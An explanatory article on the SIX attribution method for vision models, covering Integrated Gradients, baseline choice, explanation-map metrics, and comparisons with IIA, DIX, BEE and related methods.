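# Stochastic Integrated Explanations (SIX): Oren Barkan and colleagues' attribution method for vision models

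## Explanation maps, baselines and the metrics that score them

Stochastic Integrated Explanations (SIX) is a method for showing which parts of an image led a computer vision model to its prediction. Oren Barkan, Yehonatan Elisha, Jonathan Weill, Yuval Asher, Amit Eshel and Noam Koenigstein presented it in *Stochastic Integrated Explanations for Vision Models* at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining in Shanghai in December 2023. SIX compares the model's internal representation of an image with randomly drawn stand-ins for missing information, computes a heatmap from each comparison, and keeps the heatmap that scores best on a chosen metric.

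Such a heatmap is called an explanation map, or attribution map. It scores each part of the image by its contribution to one output of the model, usually the score for a single class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which predicted a cow as well as sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep in the flock. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few black sheep, a testable hypothesis that the prediction alone would not have suggested. Each class has its own map. For a photograph of two birds, the same model assigned 39% to "person", and the map for that class highlighted mostly the left-hand bird.

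### Integrated Gradients

An obvious way to make such a map is to take the gradient, which measures how steeply the class score changes when each pixel changes a little. But once a model is confident, small changes to the image barely move the score, so the gradient can be near zero on the pixels that made the model confident. This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a network of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

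Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients along a whole path instead of at its end point. The path is a straight line from a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, to the actual input:

$$z = (1 - \alpha)\, x' + \alpha\, x, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's score for the class in question, x is the input image, x′ is the baseline, and i indexes one pixel value. The point z moves along the line as α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so the integral is the average gradient on the way. In the toy network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the difference from the baseline is 2, so the attribution to x is their product, 1, which equals the entire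 rise in the output.

That match is no accident. IG satisfies a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also provides a practical check on the computation, which approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advised adding points if the attributions fail to add up. Completeness holds for any baseline, however, so a map can pass this check even if the baseline x′ is a poor choice.

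### What counts as missing

Sundararajan and colleagues justified using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame: they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Every pixel in an image classifier's input must have a value, so someone has to choose which value represents absence.

They suggested a black baseline for images. They wanted the baseline's class score to be close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself, but they also wanted the baseline to carry no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. A picture of a microscope, altered by a tiny, carefully designed perturbation, can score zero for "elephant", and a map that starts from it may show traces of the perturbation. A black image meets both requirements, as does an image of pure noise, although they thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges.

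With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels no attribution, however large their gradients, because x_i − x′_i is zero. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *XRAI* with a photograph of a black beetle, where IG gave attribution to bright background pixels and none to the centre of the beetle. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, published in the online journal Distill, found the same with the black parts of a killer whale. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. In a sense this is by design, since a method should not give attribution to missing features, but it does harm when a value that means "missing" in the baseline means something else in the data. In a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a patient's blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but would get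 no attribution with an all-zero baseline.

Kapishnikov and colleagues addressed the problem by using two baselines, black and white. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel's distances to black and white always add up to 1, so all pixels carry the same total weight. Other researchers have looked for baselines that better represent missing information.

One candidate baseline is a blurred copy of the image, which matches most people's intuition of information fading away. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel differs little from the baseline and gets little credit. The resulting maps tend to highlight edges and fine texture more than smooth surfaces.

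Uniform noise, which gives every baseline pixel a random value from the valid range, has no such bias. It still shares the black baseline's fault in scattered places, because the map shows little or no attribution wherever a random pixel happens to be close to the real one. Kapishnikov and colleagues also objected that the map changes with every run. Gaussian noise centred on the image has the same problem with chance matches. The user must also set its width, and at small widths the baseline is still the original image with some grain, so it represents absence poorly. Sturmfels and colleagues rejected another baseline, the valid image farthest from the original, because it holds so much information about the original.

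Averaging over many random baselines fills the holes but takes more computation. It also allows real photographs from the training data to serve as baselines, as in Expected Gradients. Unlike noise baselines, these photographs don't require the assumption that neighbouring pixels vary independently. Expected Gradients converges more slowly than IG with a single baseline, and according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), it often overrates irrelevant background. SIX also draws many baselines, but it selects among the resulting maps instead of averaging them.

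Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on Inception V4, a convolutional classifier. They took 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, ranked the pixels under each baseline, removed the top-ranked ones and recorded how fast the score for the true class fell. Uniform noise and training images beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring, which is a reason to be suspicious of the test. In a second experiment they removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines then performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. They called their settings for blur and noise "somewhat arbitrary" and did not choose a best baseline.

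### Scoring a map

Judging a map by eye can mislead, as Sturmfels and colleagues showed. They trained a network on handwritten digits after altering the top left corner of each image so that its brightness encoded the label. A plain edge detector produced a clear outline of the digit, while Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. The outline looked like the better explanation, but they confirmed by removing the patch that the network relied heavily on the corner.

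Researchers test an explanation map by altering the image according to the map and measuring how the model's output changes. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) scored DIX, a close relative of SIX, on eight such metrics in *Deep Integrated Explanations*. The group used the same eight for BEE, the successor to SIX.

| Metric | Procedure | Better |
|---|---|---|
| POS (positive perturbation) | Mask the most relevant pixels first; area under the accuracy curve | Lower |
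| NEG (negative perturbation) | Mask the least relevant pixels first; area under the accuracy curve | Higher |
| DEL (deletion) | Mask the most relevant pixels first; area under the class-probability curve | Lower |
| INS (insertion) | Reveal the most relevant pixels first; area under the class-probability curve | Higher |
| ADP (average drop percentage) | Weight the image by the map; average fall in confidence | Lower |
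| PIC (percentage increase in confidence) | Weight the image by the map; share of images where confidence rises | Higher |
| SIC and AIC (softmax and accuracy information curves) | Restore relevant pixels to a blurred image; area under the performance curve | Higher |

POS and NEG, in the form the group uses, come from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and tracked the model's accuracy. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first (POS, where lower is better) and slowly when the lowest-ranked are masked first (NEG, where higher is better). On a vision transformer, their method scored 17.03 on POS and 54.16 on NEG. Grad-CAM, an older technique designed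 for convolutional networks, did worse on both, scoring 34.06 and 41.52.

Higher NEG values are better, although one line in the appendix to *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly gives lower values as better. The sentence before it describes a good map as one that maintains accuracy during the masking, and the captions of the paper's results tables mark higher as better.

POS alone can miss a serious fault. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares its method with GAE, an earlier method for transformers that gives positive scores to the background and to rival classes in the picture. As long as those scores stay below the ones on the target object, the top of the ranking doesn't change and POS is about the same. NEG separates the two methods because it masks the rival class's patches first when a map gives them negative scores.

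Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion (DEL) and insertion (INS) metrics. DEL masks pixels in the same order as POS but tracks the probability of the class, so it is more sensitive. If masking a tenth of the pixels cuts the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, DEL reflects the drop but POS does not, because the class is still the top prediction. INS does the reverse, adding pixels from the most important to the least. Petsiuk and colleagues added them to a blurred copy of the image, because a model could mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion they preferred a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Barkan and colleagues set pixels to zero in both tests. Their INS scores are not comparable with those of Petsiuk and colleagues, who found that starting from a blurred image raises every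 method's score.

ADP and PIC use a single altered image in place of a sequence. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiplied each image by its map, which dims whatever the map ranks low, and compared the model's confidence before and after:

$$\mathrm{ADP} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

N is the number of images, Y_i the confidence on the full version of image i, and O_i the confidence on the masked version. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%. PIC is the percentage of images for which O_i exceeds Y_i, which can happen when the mask hides a distracting background.

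ADP and PIC both reward masks that barely change the image. A mask of all ones leaves the image untouched, so it gets a perfect ADP of zero. Barkan and colleagues conceded in the DIX paper that this makes ADP "a problematic metric", but kept it for comparability with earlier work. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed the same problem with Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative map. On the classifier VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, against 26.13% for the best genuine method in the comparison, and it raised the model's confidence on 45.51% of images, against 24.75%. A good ADP or PIC is therefore weak evidence for an explanation method unless other metrics agree.

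Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced the SIC and AIC metrics. For both, the evaluator starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels step by step. SIC plots the class probability relative to the original image, and AIC plots the accuracy, both against the information content of the partly restored image. *IDGI* (2023) measures information content by the size of the compressed file.

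All of these tests again depend on what counts as missing, because a masked pixel still has to hold some value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, varying only the fill, which could be black, average colour, noise, shuffled pixels or others. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill. Insertion rankings were steadier because 80% of the insertion score built up on images unlike anything in the model's training data, which is worrying. None of the fills they tested both removed the information and left a natural-looking image. Barkan and colleagues report in the BEE paper that the trends in their results held when they tried fills other than black. This is reassuring about their own comparisons but does not make deletion a neutral test.

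Picard and colleagues also proved that the dependence exists even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Blacking out a pixel lowers the output by the pixel's weight times its value. IG with a black baseline assigns each pixel exactly that amount, so it ranks the pixels in the ideal order and achieves the best possible deletion score. If the evaluator adds random noise instead, the expected change depends only on the weight, and the plain gradient, which IG was meant to improve on, becomes optimal.

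## Computing one map, and how SIX differs from IIA and DIX

Like IG, SIX follows a straight line from a baseline to the thing being explained, but the line runs between two versions of a representation inside the network. In a convolutional network, this representation is a stack of activation maps, or channels, each showing where one learned pattern appears in the image. In a vision transformer, it is a stack of attention matrices. This general design matches the abstract of the SIX paper, which describes integrating on internal representations at several layers to produce maps at various scales. The formula below, in slightly simplified notation, comes from Barkan and colleagues' later work on BEE, the successor to SIX.

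### From a baseline to a map

Suppose the user has chosen a layer and has a baseline b for it. Computing one map then takes six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the layer's representation, h.
2. Mix the baseline and the representation in n different proportions, giving v_1 to v_n.
3. Feed each mixture into the rest of the network and take the gradient of the class score with respect to it.
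4. Combine each gradient with its own mixture, using a function ψ.
5. Sum the results, multiply by h − b and divide by n.
6. Reduce the result to a flat grid and enlarge it to the size of the image, using a function u.

$$m = u\left(\frac{h - b}{n} \circ \sum_{k=1}^{n} \psi\left(\frac{\partial f_y(v_k)}{\partial v_k},\, v_k\right)\right), \qquad v_k = \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) b + \frac{k}{n}\, h$$

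f_y is the score for class y, computed by the part of the network after the chosen layer. The symbol ∘ means element-by-element multiplication. With n = 10, the first mixture is nine-tenths baseline and the last is the real representation. If the "layer" is the image itself and ψ returns the gradient unchanged, the formula is the discrete version of IG.

In a convolutional network, ψ multiplies each gradient by the mixture at the same position. An activation shows that a pattern is present, and the gradient shows how strongly the class score depends on it, so the product is large where both are large. The function u averages over the channels and smoothly enlarges the result with bicubic interpolation.

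Transformers need a different ψ. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each one as a token (a vector of numbers), and adds a class token that it uses to make the prediction. In each block, several attention heads compute matrices recording how much each token draws on every other token. Barkan and colleagues interpolate on these matrices. For BEE, they also pass the random baselines through a softmax so that each row has positive weights summing to 1, as in a real attention matrix.

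For ψ they use Gradient Rollout. It modifies Attention Rollout, an older technique that traces attention through the whole network by multiplying the matrices of successive blocks. Attention alone does not depend on the class in question, so Gradient Rollout first multiplies each attention matrix by its gradient:

$$A'_j = I + E_h(A_j \circ G_j)$$

$$\mathrm{GR} = A'_1 \cdot A'_2 \cdots A'_B$$

A_j denotes the attention matrices of block j, G_j their gradients, E_h the average over heads, and B the number of blocks. The identity matrix I accounts for the shortcut that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. The class token's row of the final product has one score per token. Removing the class token's score for itself leaves 196 scores, one per patch, which form a 14 × 14 grid.

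Anyone reimplementing this will need to check the published code for two details. The first is how to multiply h − b, a stack of full matrices, by the single row that Gradient Rollout returns, which the formula does not show. The second is the order of the matrix product. If each row belongs to the token receiving information, as is usual, information flows through the network as A′_B ⋯ A′_1, the reverse of the printed order. The order may matter little in practice, since Barkan, Elisha and colleagues report in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), which introduced IIA, that adding the matrices worked about as well as multiplying them.

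Gradient Rollout also assumes a class token and the same set of tokens in every block. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, warns that modern vision transformer variants break the structural assumptions behind such methods, including attention-based ones.

### Why the scores no longer add up

IG can remain complete when it is applied inside the network. In the DIX paper, Barkan and colleagues derive completeness for plain gradients at any layer, integrated along a smooth path from the baseline to the representation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) relies on this property for hidden units and notes that the simpler method of multiplying activation by gradient lacks it.

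The guarantee no longer holds when ψ multiplies the gradient by the representation. Over a short stretch of the path, the gradient times the distance moved is the change in the score, and these changes add up to the total change. Multiplying each one by an activation changes the sum. In the saturated toy network of the previous section, IG gave x a credit of 1 for the path from 0 to 2, matching the rise in the output. With the product, only the first half of the path contributes, because the gradient is zero afterwards. The value of x rises from 0 to 1 over that half, so the average of value times gradient over the whole path is a quarter. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of one half, although the output rose by 1.

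Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, work out the shortfall when a weight g(α) multiplies the gradient along the path:

$$R = \int_0^1 \left(1 - g(\alpha)\right) F'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

F′(α) is the rate at which the score changes along the path. R is zero if the weight equals 1 wherever the score is changing, but it is generally not zero. Multiplying by the representation effectively gives each element its own weight, so there is no reason to expect the shortfall to be zero.

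With a baseline of zero, the weight also grows in proportion to the distance travelled, so gradients near the baseline count least. A saturated feature depends on those gradients for its credit, so multiplying by the weight removes part of the benefit of path integration.

These maps also can't be checked or read the way IG's can. With IG, attributions that fail to add up are a sign of too few steps, and a score can be read as a share of the prediction. Metrics such as POS and DEL are unaffected because they use only the ranking of the pixels.

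Barkan and colleagues justify the product empirically. They tested DIX over three layers with and without it, on ResNet101 and on ViT-Base, a vision transformer. Removing the product worsened all eight metrics on both models, mostly by about a point. On ResNet101, NEG fell from 57.13 to 56.05 and POS rose from 17.11 to 18.13.

### Choosing the layer and the number of steps

Integrating inside the network makes a larger difference than the product, though only on some metrics. In the BEE paper's comparisons on ResNet101, ordinary IG scored 45.66 on NEG and 39.87 on INS. A version that integrates on the last layer, still from a single baseline, scored 55.41 and 47.53, but was very slightly worse than IG on POS and DEL. Barkan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the grainy, sparse maps that pixel-level integration produces. Such a map can rank enough important pixels highly to do well when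 the top-ranked pixels are removed first, but still rank the rest of the object poorly.

Early internal layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges, and late ones to whole objects. But late layers of a convolutional network are coarse. The last layer of ResNet101 has a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard 224 × 224 image. The penultimate layer has a 14 × 14 grid.

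Barkan and colleagues measured the trade-off for IIA by moving its internal integration from the last layer of ResNet101 to the penultimate one. POS improved from 16.69 to 12.61 and DEL from 12.82 to 10.32. The other six metrics got worse, with ADP rising from 12.31 to 38.46. On ViT-Base, where every layer has the same resolution, the last layer did better on all eight metrics. So the penultimate layer's advantage in POS and DEL on ResNet101 probably comes from its finer grid, and the last layer has the better features.

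This gives a method like SIX a reason to use several layers. With maps at different scales to choose from, it can use a fine one for DEL and a coarse one for NEG. In the main experiments with BEE, however, Barkan and colleagues used only the last layer, and they mention earlier layers as a possible improvement. Choosing layers also requires some knowledge of the model. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) lists this as a drawback of methods that use internal layers, particularly for vision transformers.

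The number of steps matters less. The BEE paper gives scores and running times for the last-layer version of IG on ResNet101, using 1,000 random images:

| Steps | NEG (higher is better) | POS (lower is better) | PIC (higher is better) | Runtime (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.86 | 18.16 | 35.12 | 198 |
| 10 | 55.41 | 17.39 | 36.54 | 209 |
| 50 | 55.49 | 17.31 | 36.46 | 321 |
| 100 | 55.52 | 17.28 | 36.31 | 496 |

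Going from 10 steps to 100 more than doubles the runtime. Four of the eight metrics improve by about a tenth of a point or less, and the other four get slightly worse. However, all eight scores for 10 steps are identical to those the paper lists for the same method next to results from the full test set of 50,000 images. The 10-step row may therefore not come from the 1,000 images, in which case differences this small mean even less. It is still plausible that 10 steps are enough here.

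Ten is few by the standards of pixel-level IG. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), for example, uses between 50 and 300. One reason lies in the architecture. After the last convolutional block of a ResNet, only average pooling and one linear layer remain, so the class score before the final softmax is a linear function of the representation. Its gradient is the same at every point on the path, and no saturation is left for the integral to correct. With the product as ψ, the sum over steps approaches an expression that needs no integration at all:

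$$(h - b) \circ g \circ \frac{h + b}{2} = \frac{g \circ (h^2 - b^2)}{2}$$

where g is the constant gradient and the squares are taken element by element. If the user explains the probability after the softmax, the gradient does vary along the path. It also varies at earlier layers and for attention matrices, where more of the network lies between the representation and the score. For those cases a test on ResNet101's last layer is weak evidence that 10 steps suffice, and with no completeness check available, a user would have to compare maps at different step counts.

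Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that anyone who publishes an attribution map should also report the assumptions behind it. For a map of this kind, that means reporting at least the layer, the baseline, the number of steps and the choice of ψ.

### Three ways to use several layers

IIA, DIX and SIX all appeared in 2023 and come from the same group. They differ mainly in how they combine layers and where they start the path.

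| | IG | IIA | DIX | SIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrates over | Input image | Image and the last one or two layers | Last two or three layers | Internal representations at several layers |
| Baseline | Fixed, often black | Fixed | Fixed | Random |
| Combining layers | One layer only | Nested integrals | Average of separate maps | Best-scoring map kept |
| Candidate maps per image | 1 | 1 | 1 | Many |
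| Gradient computations, n steps | n | n² or n³ | 2n or 3n | n per map in BEE's formula, plus scoring |

IIA places one integral inside another. In its simplest version, with two integrals, the outer one runs over the image and the inner one over the last layer:

$$m = \int_0^1 \left[(h - r) \circ \int_0^1 q \; da_2\right] da_1$$

The procedure first fades the image towards its baseline, to a level a_1, and runs the faded image through the network to obtain the representation h. It then interpolates between a fixed internal baseline r and h, with a_2 setting the level, and evaluates q at each point. In a convolutional network, q is again the representation times its gradient. The procedure repeats these steps for every level of fading, so the result is based on the representations of a series of images, from nearly blank to complete.

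IIA reduces to IG's formula when it interpolates only the image and q is the plain gradient, because the inner integral then disappears and h − r becomes the difference between the image and its baseline.

With n steps per integral, nesting integrals over k layers requires n^k evaluations of q. Ten steps per integral means 100 evaluations for two layers, and adding a third integral, over the penultimate layer, raises the number to 1,000. Barkan and colleagues point out that a graphics processor can evaluate many points at once, so the running time can approach that of a single forward and backward pass. For the triple integral, this requires enough memory for a batch of 1,000, which they consider manageable on high-performance hardware.

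DIX treats each layer separately, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. It computes one integral for the last layer, another for the penultimate layer and, in its larger version, a third for the layer before that, then averages the maps. Barkan and colleagues also tried multiplying two maps, which keeps only the regions that both highlight. On ResNet101 this lowered PIC from 40.21 to 28.46 and worsened the other seven metrics too.

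A SIX candidate map most resembles one of DIX's separate integrals, since in BEE's formula each candidate also comes from a single layer. It is hard to tell from the group's experiments how well one such integral does on its own. For ViT-Base, integrating over the last layer's attention alone scored 46.43 on NEG in the IIA paper and 55.98 in the DIX paper. The IIA figure is for maps of the true class and the DIX figure is for maps of the predicted class, but that choice changes the scores of the two rival transformer methods in the IIA paper by only about a point, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

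SIX adds a random starting point, the baseline, to DIX's integral. "Stochastic" refers to this baseline and not to the path, which is a straight line in BEE's formula, so the same baseline always gives the same map. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* instead builds its path by random exploration of the input space.

A random baseline can still change a map considerably. For convolutional networks, IIA and DIX set the baseline to the lowest value in each channel, so the difference h − b is never negative. A random baseline can exceed the real activation, which makes the difference negative and can give a strongly activated position with a positive gradient a negative score. In the linear case above, all candidate maps from the last layer share the term g ∘ h²/2 and differ only in the subtracted term g ∘ b²/2.

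## Drawing random baselines and choosing a map

SIX uses the variation between random baselines. In their abstract, Barkan and colleagues model the baseline as a random tensor, an array of random numbers with the same shape as the representation. They reason that no baseline suits every image and every metric, so trying many should find a better map than choosing one in advance.

The most direct evidence for this comes from BEE. Barkan and colleagues compared five types of baseline on ResNet101 and counted how often each type produced the best map for an image. These are the win rates, in per cent:

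| Baseline type | NEG | POS | INS | DEL | ADP | PIC | SIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 46 | 27 | 41 | 19 | 35 | 56 | 29 | 36 |
| Uniform noise | 32 | 39 | 26 | 51 | 28 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Blur | 6 | 16 | 9 | 24 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| Constant | 12 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Training data | 4 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The best type of baseline depends on the metric. Gaussian noise produces the best map in 46% of cases on NEG but only 19% on DEL, where uniform noise does so in 51%. A user who chose Gaussian noise for its NEG results would miss the best map on DEL for about four images in five.

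It is harder to tell from these numbers whether different images need different baselines. Two batches of draws from the same distribution would each win about half the time by luck, so a 46% win rate doesn't mean that the other 54% of images needed another type. Counting only the best map also favours types whose maps vary a lot, which puts "training data" at a disadvantage because each of its maps is an average of 100 maps and varies little from one draw to the next. The counts also date from after BEE had learned which types to prefer, so if it drew those types more often, they had more chances to win.

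### The selection rule

The BEE paper writes the selection as a maximum over all the maps from all the draws and layers:

$$m^{*} = \underset{m \in M}{\arg\max}\; s(m), \qquad M = \bigcup_{l \in \mathcal{I}} \{m^{l1}, \dots, m^{lT}\}$$

Here s(m) is the map's score on the metric, 𝓘 is the set of chosen layers and T is the number of baselines per layer. Eight baselines at each of three layers would give 24 candidate maps. For metrics such as DEL, where lower is better, the rule picks the map with the lowest score. Barkan and colleagues point out that such a small set may not contain the best possible map.

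The winning map depends on the metric, so one image can have up to eight "best" maps. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often want a single explanation that does well on several metrics, but leave that to future work. Several candidates can also tie on PIC, because for a single image it records only whether the model's confidence rose.

A representation with two cells illustrates the rule. Let the score be f(v) = v₁v₂ + v₁ and the real representation be h = (2, 1), so f(h) = 4. The gradient is (v₂ + 1, v₁). The group's methods multiply it by v, which gives the integrand (v₁v₂ + v₁, v₁v₂).

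From the baseline (0, 0), the path is (2a, a), with a running from 0 to 1. The exact integral gives

$$(2, 1) \circ \int_0^1 (2a^2 + 2a,\; 2a^2)\, da = (2, 1) \circ \left(\tfrac{5}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \left(\tfrac{10}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

From the baseline (2, 0), the path is (2, a), and the map is

$$(0, 1) \circ \int_0^1 (2a + 2,\; 2a)\, da = (0, 1) \circ (3, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The baseline (2, 0) already contains the full value of v₁, so v₁ gets no credit. For the same reason, black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black.

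A deletion test sets each map's top-ranked cell to zero and measures the new score, where lower is better. The map (10/3, 2/3) ranks v₁ first, and zeroing v₁ lowers the score from 4 to 0. The map (0, 1) ranks v₂ first, and zeroing v₂ lowers the score only to 2. The test therefore selects (10/3, 2/3).

The example also shows the loss of completeness. The map (0, 1) sums to 1, although the score rises by 2 between its baseline and h. The other map sums to the correct total of 4, but by coincidence. With h = (1, 1), the same calculation from a zero baseline gives 7/6 instead of 2.

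The outcome also depends on how the evaluator fills deleted cells. If it used the values in (2, 0) instead of zeros, deleting v₁ would change nothing, deleting v₂ would still lower the score to 2, and the test would keep (0, 1). Selection can therefore favour a baseline simply because it resembles the values the metric uses for missing information.

Random draws make it likely that at least one candidate is good. If the baseline value for v₁ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the value for v₂ stays at 0, the map ranks v₁ first whenever the draw is below about 1.66. One draw succeeds 83% of the time, and at least one of two succeeds 97% of the time. Real maps rank thousands of pixels, so another draw could nearly always do better.

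### Choosing a distribution

Sampling does not spare the user a choice. As Sturmfels and colleagues observe in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the problem of choosing a baseline becomes the problem of choosing a distribution of baselines. The abstract of the SIX paper leaves the distribution open. Barkan and colleagues specify five for BEE:

- **Gaussian noise** centred on the real representation, with a randomly chosen strength.
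- **Uniform noise** between the lowest and highest values in each channel.
- **Blur**, a smoothed copy of the representation, with a smoothing width drawn from 0 to 50.
- **Constant** values, drawn from each channel's range.
- **Training data**, the representations of 100 random training images, whose maps are then averaged.

The success of Gaussian noise in the win rates is puzzling. Write the baseline as b = h + ε, where ε is the noise. At the last layer of ResNet101, when the user explains the score before the softmax, the expression g ∘ (h² − b²)/2 from the previous section becomes

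$$-\,g \circ \left(h \circ \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\right)$$

Over many draws, the term with hε averages to zero because the noise is as often negative as positive, leaving −gσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The average map is flat because σ² is constant within each channel, and average pooling makes the gradient g constant there too. Any pattern in an individual map comes from the particular noise drawn, which causes larger variations where the activations are strong.

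Yet Gaussian noise is most often the best baseline on NEG, INS, ADP and PIC. The selection step may favor draws that score well by chance, or the released code may handle signs differently from the printed formula. Anyone using this type of baseline should look at several unselected maps before relying on the selected one.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, object more broadly to noise because noisy samples do not look like natural images, so the gradients at those samples may reveal little about how the model treats real ones. They passed 1,000 samples of each kind through ResNet50 and found that its internal representations of noisy images did not align well with those of natural images. When they fine-tuned the model on images with added noise and altered brightness, the explanations got worse. They think this happened because the model had learned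 to ignore the noise. They propose removing information instead, by setting a random 60% to 80% of the pixels to zero, and averaging the gradients.

The theory behind this objection is not strong. It assumes that pixels are independent, which they are not in natural images, and the evaluation measures the mutual information between image and explanation, the same quantity that the method sets out to maximise. The objection was made against SmoothGrad, an older method that adds noise to the input image. SIX draws its baselines inside the network, so the objection applies to it only by analogy.

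The effect of an unnatural baseline depends on the layer. After the last block of a ResNet, the gradient of the pre-softmax score is constant, so the baseline can't distort it. Distortion is possible at earlier layers and in attention matrices, because the rest of the network has to process mixtures that no real image would produce. Training-data baselines at least start from representations of real images. They rarely win in BEE's comparison, but that is weak evidence against them because of the averaging over 100 maps.

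### Averaging instead of selecting

The usual way to handle random baselines is to average the maps. Expected Gradients does this with IG, as Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[(x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

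D is the training data. Each sample pairs one random training image x′ with one random point α on the path, which avoids computing a full integral for every baseline. The attributions keep an averaged form of completeness, summing to the model's output for x minus its average output over the baselines. Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, usually by small margins.

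Averaging doesn't use the metric, so the metric can still serve as a separate test. But poor baselines count as much as good ones. In the two-cell example, averaging one map from (0, 0) with three from (2, 0) gives (5/6, 11/12), which wrongly ranks v₂ first. Selecting by deletion would still pick the one good map.

A compromise is to weight the baselines. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compute an IG map from each of six baselines. For each map, they find the smallest number of pixels they must mask, in the map's order of importance, to reduce the class score to a set fraction of its original value. Maps that need fewer masked pixels get more weight in the average. Selecting a single map is the extreme case, in which that map gets all the weight.

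This weighting improved deletion scores by 19% to 36% over equal weighting across seven architectures. Some of that gain is expected, since the weights come from a masking test much like deletion. But an overlap score also improved, by 6% to 19%, so the gain probably doesn't come only from fitting the metric. The weighting requires extra model evaluations for each baseline.

The path can also be random. Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, keep the baseline fixed and move each pixel from its baseline value to its real value at its own random pace. They set the step sizes by breaking a stick of length 1 into random pieces. Networks with ReLU units are linear within each of many regions, and each path crosses a different set of regions, so a single path gives a somewhat arbitrary sample of gradients. Averaging over paths reduces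 that noise. On the classifier VGG-16, it lowered the deletion score from IG's 0.036 to 0.019.

Jeon and colleagues also use the spread of the results. They treat each pixel's attributions across paths as a normal distribution and map the probability that the attribution exceeds a threshold. Selecting a single map discards the spread, so a region that scores highly only in the selected map looks just as important as one that scores highly in all eight.

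*Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, by other researchers, presents SIGMA, which uses no input baseline. SIGMA starts at the image and moves towards lower confidence. At each step, it adds and subtracts a random perturbation, uses the two resulting confidence values to estimate which direction lowers confidence, and moves the image that way. It stops when confidence falls below 1%. SIGMA scales each step's gradients to sum to that step's fall in confidence, and averages seven such paths to produce the final map. The paths also give a standard error for every pixel. On ResNet50, SIGMA scored 0.60 on SIC against 0.53 for IG, but on a vision transformer it scored 0.75 against IG's 0.76.

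SIGMA removes the user's choice of baseline, but its paths end at images that people can recognise and the model can't. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against such baselines, which have a low score but still carry plenty of signal.

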